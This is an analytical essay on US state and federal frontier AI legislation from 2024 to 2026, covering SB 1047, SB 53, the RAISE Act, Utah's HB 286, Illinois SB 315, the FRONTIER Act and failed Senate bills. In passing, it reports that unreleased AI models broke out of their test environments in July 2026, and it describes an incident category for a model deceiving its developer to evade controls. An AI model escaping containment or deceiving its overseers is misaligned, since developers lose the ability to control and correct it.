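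The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, on industry advice, Wiener removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. The Assembly then approved the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The bill's 30 votes in the 40-member Senate would have been enough, but its 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly were six short.

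In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might have to act alone, but he objected to the bill's scope. He argued that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law covering only the most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He called for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

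Newsom's message does not mention liability or the shutdown duty, so it offers no direct support for the argument that liability sank the bill. The stated reason for the veto also fits poorly with the law Newsom signed a year later, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, focusing it even more on the largest companies. Newsom may have accepted a narrow scope because the duties were lighter, or may have had reasons that the message left out. Newsom did open the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

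### How a working group led to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts to propose a framework for frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and, after comments from outside reviewers such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. In July Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to put the group's recommendations into law. This gave SB 53 a political advantage over SB 1047, because Newsom would have found it harder to explain vetoing a bill based on recommendations he had requested from people he had chosen.

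The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The new bill dropped the duty to prepare a plan before training starts, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the claim for damages, the customer checks for computing clusters and the supervisory board.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, the published safety document (now called a "frontier AI framework"), incident reports and whistleblower protections. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of using its own models internally. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

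Wiener also added reporting duties. A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their risk assessments. These large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Each year the state's technology department must advise the legislature on whether the law's definitions still fit.

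The bill also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The committee lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators deleted independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the weakened version.

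The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The Senate's last vote on SB 1047, the stricter bill, had been 30 to 9, so the outcomes differed because of the governor's decision, not because the concessions in SB 53 won over senators.

### New York's RAISE Act

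New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so it went beyond disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul did not veto it. Instead of vetoing a bill, New York governors can agree with legislative leaders to sign it on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it.

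Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace everything the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had written with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). For a time she treated this as her best offer and the legislators refused it, but their leaders then won some stronger provisions. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the bill, as drafted, would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

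The amending bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027. Hochul had also signed the original text, but no company ever had to comply with it.

New York's amended RAISE Act copies California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators gained stronger state supervision of companies. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. The rulemaking power may matter more over time, because the office can make the duties more precise without another vote. California's legislators removed a similar power from their bill.

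### Utah's HB 286 and the White House memo

Utah's HB 286 closely resembled the law California had just enacted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced it in January 2026. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), applied to developers that used at least 10^26 operations, with the main duties on those earning $500 million or more. They would have to publish a public safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million if repeated. Companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also need a child protection plan.

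A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286 on 27 January. On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo to the state Senate majority leader, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The memo, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no further reason. Casey Snider, the Republican House majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside without a vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

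Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 died in the Senate, but the legislative history kept by the Better Utah Institute shows that it never left the House.

The administration's reasons are unclear. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026). President Trump's December 2025 order opposing state regulation of AI made an exception for child safety, and HB 286 was partly a child safety bill.

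The White House has no vote in the Utah legislature, so it was not a veto player in Tsebelis's terms, and a count of the formal hurdles would not have included it. It stopped the bill because the people who controlled the House calendar belonged to the president's party and chose to defer to the White House. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said legislators would keep studying the proposal and that the administration's concerns were understandable.

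White House opposition did Fiefia little harm with Republican primary voters. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many issues affect a primary. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, and legislators are considering mandatory audits, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

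### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois enacted the only wholly new frontier law of 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which had sponsors from both parties, on 6 July. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law follows California's on thresholds and frameworks and New York's on 72-hour incident reports. It also requires annual independent third-party audits from 2028, two years before the audits that California's legislators deleted would have started. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in the California or New York laws, though WTOP News describes a one-off audit in New York's version.

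The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses some weaknesses of company-chosen auditors. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who mainly checks whether it has published the required documents and followed its own framework. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. By contrast, TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

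Illinois has also come closer than any other state to setting a condition on training. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but nothing about the training run. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The provision creates a register of companies and gives the state no power to refuse a filing on safety grounds. A developer that trains its models elsewhere must file only if it deploys or operates them in Illinois.

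Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states' largely harmonised rules are in practice a national standard. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same approach, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two further laws. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

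### The five designs compared

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | HB 286, Utah | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Veto, September 2024 | Applies since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 | No floor vote, 2026 | Applies from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who agreed | Both chambers | Both chambers and the governor | Both chambers and the governor, after a rewrite | One House committee | Both chambers and the governor |
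| Duty on training | Safety plan, security and shutdown ability before training | Published framework, including security of unreleased weights | Published safety framework | Published safety plan, including security of unreleased weights | Company filing, published framework, annual audit |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
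| Who could block it | Governor, who did | Governor | Governor, who obtained the rewrite | House leaders, who did | Governor |
| Further rules needed | Yearly rules on thresholds and audits | A system for incident reports | Rules from a new state office | A system for incident reports | Forms, fees and a system for incident reports |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
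| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost; 30% if repeated | $1 million | $1 million; $3 million if repeated | $1 million; $3 million if repeated | $1 million; $3 million if repeated |

### Whether disclosure passes where liability fails

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have barred a company from releasing a model that was too dangerous, whatever it had disclosed. No state has yet applied a law of that kind to frontier models. People who compare these bills often conclude that a state can enact disclosure duties but not liability. However, "limits on conduct" describes what the two bills had in common more accurately than "liability" does.

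As a statistical claim this is weak. Counting the RAISE Act twice, once as the legislature passed it and once as amended, gives six texts. Two limited conduct, and neither survived in that form. Four relied on disclosure, and three became law. Suppose that design made no difference and that three of the six texts failed at random. The chance that both of the restrictive ones would be among the failures is

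3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

A pattern this strong would occur by chance one time in five. The texts are also not independent, because every later bill borrowed from SB 53.

The comparisons within a single state are more convincing because they hold the party and the governor constant. Newsom received both kinds of bill a year apart, with nearly the same support in the Senate, and signed only the one that relied on disclosure. Hochul received a bill that limited releases and replaced the limits with disclosure requirements. In both states the governor, whose signature the sponsors needed, insisted on removing the strict duties, as veto player theory predicts. But other things had changed in California between the two decisions. For example, the working group had issued its report, and leading companies had published their own frameworks.

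Utah's HB 286 shows that a disclosure-based design is not enough to get a bill passed. The bill was about as demanding as SB 53, and a committee of Fiefia's own party supported it without dissent. Design seems to affect which bills a governor open to regulation will sign, but it did not satisfy a White House that opposed state regulation as such. The White House called the bill unfixable and did not offer a redraft.

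Disclosure requirements also pass more easily because they burden the leading companies less. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. Anthropic, for example, had published a framework before it supported the bill. For such companies the duty has little depth in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, meaning that it requires little they would not have done anyway.

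What can pass is still changing. California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois enacted one a year later. Governor Newsom, who vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, has since recommended that the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some minds, which would fit the theory of pivotal votes, but the Illinois legislature passed its bill before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July.

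### How far the enacted laws constrain training

None of the three laws specifies how risky a model may be, how well a developer must guard it or when training must stop. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the framework and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by describing a weak procedure and then following it.

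The compute threshold may also miss important models, since according to Kaplan most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but its framework and reports need to cover only the models above it. The Illinois text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total but does not mention distillation.

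California requires developers to report critical incidents, but its legislators limited several categories to events that cause actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have to report it as a critical incident only if someone died or was injured as a result. Utah's bill would have counted the theft itself as an incident. In California, a break-in by an unreleased model, like those disclosed in July 2026, counts if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. Otherwise it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

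The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, while fines in the European Union can reach 3%. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $200,000, which is under four hours of that company's revenue.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI moves faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A statute that required a particular safety test in 2024 might well have been useless by 2026. This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into statute, but not against a general duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047, because such a duty adapts as industry practice improves.

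The laws also make it riskier for a company to break its word. A large developer in California must follow its framework and must not make materially misleading statements about whether it does. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies that weakened their earlier promises to pause development did not have to explain the change to anyone. Employees who work on safety can report a violation to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. This provision may affect training more than any other, because these employees know what happens during a training run and outside readers of a framework do not.

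### Enforcement so far

Only California's law applied during 2026, so no state official could have brought a case under the New York or Illinois acts. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the duties, and private citizens cannot sue, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. If an attorney general lacks the staff or interest to bring cases, the law would have no effect.

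From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will not learn which companies were involved. Illinois will not publish its first summary until 2029. If a developer ignored its own framework, neither California summary would show it unless an employee reported it or a serious incident occurred.

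## What happened to cross-party bills in the US Congress

While states were passing frontier AI laws, members of Congress were working on bills to stop states from regulating AI and bills to impose federal duties on the companies that build the strongest models. Because the two aims appeal to different people, the most ambitious cross-party proposals have offered one in return for the other. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither.

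### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Sponsors chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one through reconciliation, which requires a simple majority rather than the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. But the Byrd Rule lets senators strike any part of such a bill that does not mainly concern federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted that version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

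The condition gave opponents a new argument. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), campaigners warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million meant for AI. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the proposal.

Reconciliation avoids the filibuster but leaves a party little room for dissent. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so with every Democrat opposed they could lose three votes and still win on the vice president's tie-break. By the night of 30 June, at least four Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Cruz tried to win back one of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, by cutting the pause to five years and exempting laws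 on children's online safety and on people's likenesses, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Campaigners argued that a loophole would still undo Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Democrats in an amendment to delete the moratorium.

The Senate adopted that amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) calls this a vote "not to interfere" with state rules. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, which the four Republican dissenters were enough to defeat. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, so Cruz voted to delete his own provision, presumably because he had already lost.

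Supporters later tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had fought the moratorium, welcomed the omission but told Fox News that he agreed Congress should "create one standard" (*Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*).

### Executive Order 14365

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, using powers that did not require Congress. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In the order, Trump also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws.

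The request to Congress was necessary because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Federal law displaces state law only when it comes from the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or a rule made under one of them. The Supreme Court applied the same limit to President Bush in *Medellín*. Trump's order could make state regulation riskier and more expensive but could not end it. New York and Illinois both completed frontier AI laws in the seven months after he signed the order.

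The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. It called on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" while leaving alone generally applicable state laws, such as consumer protection laws. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing agencies and "industry-led standards". Blackburn, whose defection had helped defeat the moratorium, was now willing to limit the states in exchange for other protections. She drafted a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech.

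### The June 2026 draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. She gave the model's hacking abilities as her reason, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before it is formally introduced. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

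The draft's frontier provisions came largely from state law. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a risk framework. All frontier developers would have to report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the office would also license private "independent verification organizations" to examine the large developers twice a year. These duties would expire after three years.

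In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting its training goals, training it and deciding whether it is safe to release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced criticism for considering such a freeze.

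Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, worried about the breadth of that clause. Bullock called the federal provisions the best yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how a court would apply it. The clause could preempt a state law about which data a company may train on, for example, even though such a law has nothing to do with catastrophes and the draft put no federal rule in its place. Bullock would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

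Bullock also disputed the view that the federal duties added little to the state ones. California cannot make a company that publishes a vague framework write a better one, whereas the draft let the Commerce Department set minimum standards. Federal officials would also gain experience they would need if AI later required much stricter control. But Bullock acknowledged that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety, and that a developer might be able to hire an assessor and then ignore the assessor's advice.

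Opposition came within hours. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and several consumer groups objected to the preemption clause, while two software industry associations supported the draft. Republican support was also uncertain, because the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

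### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

On 23 July the same six members introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's disclosure that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment was in the news that week. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited it in the bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

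The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. A "large" developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies fall into the last tier.

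The test counts spending as well as revenue, so it covers companies that invest billions before they sell much. But because it requires both, a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. If it never released a model, its main duty would be to report incidents.

The bill also lets a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must aim to include models that pose catastrophic risk while taking account of gains in efficiency. Those gains let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. By Kaplan's figures, the bill's framework, assessments and emergency powers would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the under secretary could not extend them to those models without a new statute.

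### Audits, assessors and the missing penalty

Large developers would have to publish a risk framework, comply with it and hire an outsider to audit their compliance every year, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an assessment by an IVO at least every six months. This is harder than an audit of whether the company followed its framework, because the assessor must judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

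Under the bill, safeguards are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The California, New York and Illinois laws contain no such test, but the bill's test is loose. A model with very large expected economic benefits could pass despite a considerable risk. Assessors would also have to quantify both the benefits and the risk, which nobody knows how to do well.

Because the company chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor may be tempted to be lenient, which the bill tries to counter. Assessors must have a government licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They lose the licence if a model they approved turns out not to meet the standard, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Assessors send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes first.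 In return, licensed assessors are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

After a report of weaknesses, the company has 14 days to describe how it will correct them, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, denying it access or not replying. It contains no fine for leaving a weakness uncorrected, although it requires the under secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Bullock's complaint about the June draft therefore still applies to problems that are serious but not emergencies.

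The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in California's law. Developers would have to report stolen model weights or the loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. The break-ins of July 2026 would almost certainly have qualified.

### The power to suspend development

Section 8 is the strongest training standard in any cross-party bill so far. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same casualty and dollar thresholds for a catastrophe as SB 53.

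A suspension would have two stages. The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement, after letting the company respond unless the danger left no time. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, with the burden of proof on the government. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. A company might therefore have to stop for up to 135 days before the government had to renew its case, one and a half times as long as the 90-day training run in the first section's example. During the provisional stage, courts could hear only constitutional objections. Breaking an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

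The bill defines its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A secretary could therefore argue that the risk need only exist now, even if the disaster is years away, though a court might well read the definition more narrowly.

The bill would also give companies some protection. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, without a hearing or a time limit. Under the bill, a similar action would need written reasons and would expire. An administration could try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

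Enforcement would depend on the secretary, who could decline to issue an order even after an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk and referred it within the required 72 hours. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the office that would run the system. The July bill only names an under secretary and lets that official charge registration fees, hence the title of one critical essay, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

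The emergency power could be used from the day the bill became law, but the developers' duties would take longer to apply. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the main regulations would have been due by 30 June. Existing large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have had to hire an assessor within a year of the first IVO being licensed, so probably by mid-2028.

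### What would happen to state laws

The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. This is narrower than the June freeze, which would have covered every state law on AI development, and is close to Bullock's one-for-one exchange. But the July bill has no expiry date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years.

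The word "new" could mean that states may keep their existing laws, or that they may not add to what federal law requires. The sponsors meant the second, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Judges do not always follow a sponsor's summary, so companies and states would probably have litigated the word's meaning.

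A state power to shut down a dangerous model, which Newsom has recommended for California, does not obviously fall within the three areas, and Section 8 is exclusive only for federal officials. But a state requirement for approval before training would be preempted, because the audit category includes any approval a developer must obtain in connection with catastrophic risk.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
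|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Three House members from each party | The same six, later joined by others |
| Duty on training | Published framework, outside assessments | The same, plus registration, a yearly audit and possible suspension |
| Trigger | A frontier model; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending |
| Who could block it | House committees, 41 senators, the president | House committees, 41 senators, the president |
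| Further rules needed | Commerce Department regulations | Three sets of regulations within 180 days |
| Who enforces it | US attorney general; state ones in some cases | The same, plus the commerce secretary for suspensions |
| State laws | Three-year freeze on laws about development | Permanent ban on new duties in three areas |

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

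After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

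Obernolte considered the federal duties worth accepting because they came with a single national rule. Floor preemption removes that rule, since a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. For Trahan, floor preemption answers the main Democratic objection to the June draft. The change makes the bill easier to pass in the next House but harder in the Senate.

### One objection in the Senate

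Senators made three attempts at AI safety legislation in September 2026, and none reached a vote. The first was a bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. It grew out of a bill that the Commerce Committee had approved in 2024. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people involved considered the new bill the only one with a chance before 2027. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* reported that senators differed over how far it should go.

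Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave one reason for Democratic doubts in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, saying that much of the bill was about reporting incidents afterwards and that Congress could not wait for an incident before working out how to prevent one. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) reported that Thune blamed Democrats for the delay and accused them of politicising the issue. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that by 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on anonymous sources, that attributed a later hold-up to disagreements with Anthropic.

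The other two attempts used unanimous consent. The Senate's ordinary procedure is slow. Sixteen senators must sign a motion to end debate, the vote comes two days later and needs 60 votes, and up to 30 more hours of debate may follow. Supporters of a contested bill often have to do this once to take it up and again to finish it. Senators can skip these steps if nobody objects, and most uncontroversial business passes this way. A single objection doesn't defeat a bill, but it sends the bill back to the ordinary procedure, which needs floor time that only the majority leader can easily provide.

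Even mild opposition is therefore fatal. If each of the 100 senators had just a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of no objection would be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to be able to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to do so. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", according to A News. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay. Paul's concern about the drafting was reasonable, since a vague definition of "advanced" could cover ordinary software, but a compute threshold would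 have addressed it.

Kennedy conceded before the attempt that there was "no appetite" for regulation among Senate Republicans. One senator's objection doesn't show how many others agreed with it, so Kennedy's remark is better evidence that the bill would have failed anyway.

On 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House Accord, Warner sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill would have given the government access to frontier models 45 days before release. An earlier Warner bill had asked for 21 days, without requiring government approval, and Trump's June order allowed up to 30 days of voluntary access (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*). These are release standards, though a developer would have to finish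 its model weeks before release.

The bill's sponsors were Warner and two other Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, so a Republican objection was easy to foresee. Sponsors sometimes make such requests mainly to put opponents on record before an election. Cruz was also negotiating a competing bill. In 2024, he and a few other Republicans had kept several industry-backed AI bills out of year-end legislation because Cruz saw them as an extension of President Biden's approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

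### Who should write the rules

Republicans who favour regulation don't all want the same kind. Hawley effectively opposes letting the industry write its own rules. After the moratorium failed to get into the defense bill, he said a national standard could start by banning chatbots for minors, which would take a source of users away from some companies. With Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, he has also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. Under such a liability rule, a court decides after the event whether a company is at fault, and the company cannot protect itself just by following a framework it drafted. The federal framework of March 2026 instead favours industry-led standards.

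Frontier companies have made their own proposals. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The legislation he outlined in November would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside companies, let the government block models that fail tests, and impose a waiting period before a powerful model helps build its successor.

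The FRONTIER Act has close equivalents to some of Amodei's proposals. Its assessors could see unredacted records and speak to staff. But the act would let the government stop a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, while Amodei would let it stop a model for failing a test. The act also has no waiting period. Trahan's rewrite would require disclosure and audits of AI-led development but would not delay it.

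Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. The charge is plausible in principle, because audits and assessments cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, and Anthropic can afford them. Sacks objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations for the same reason, since it would include smaller developers.

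President Trump had made a nearly opposite objection in September, when he asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin the leading companies, those companies are unlikely to want the rules to protect them from smaller competitors.

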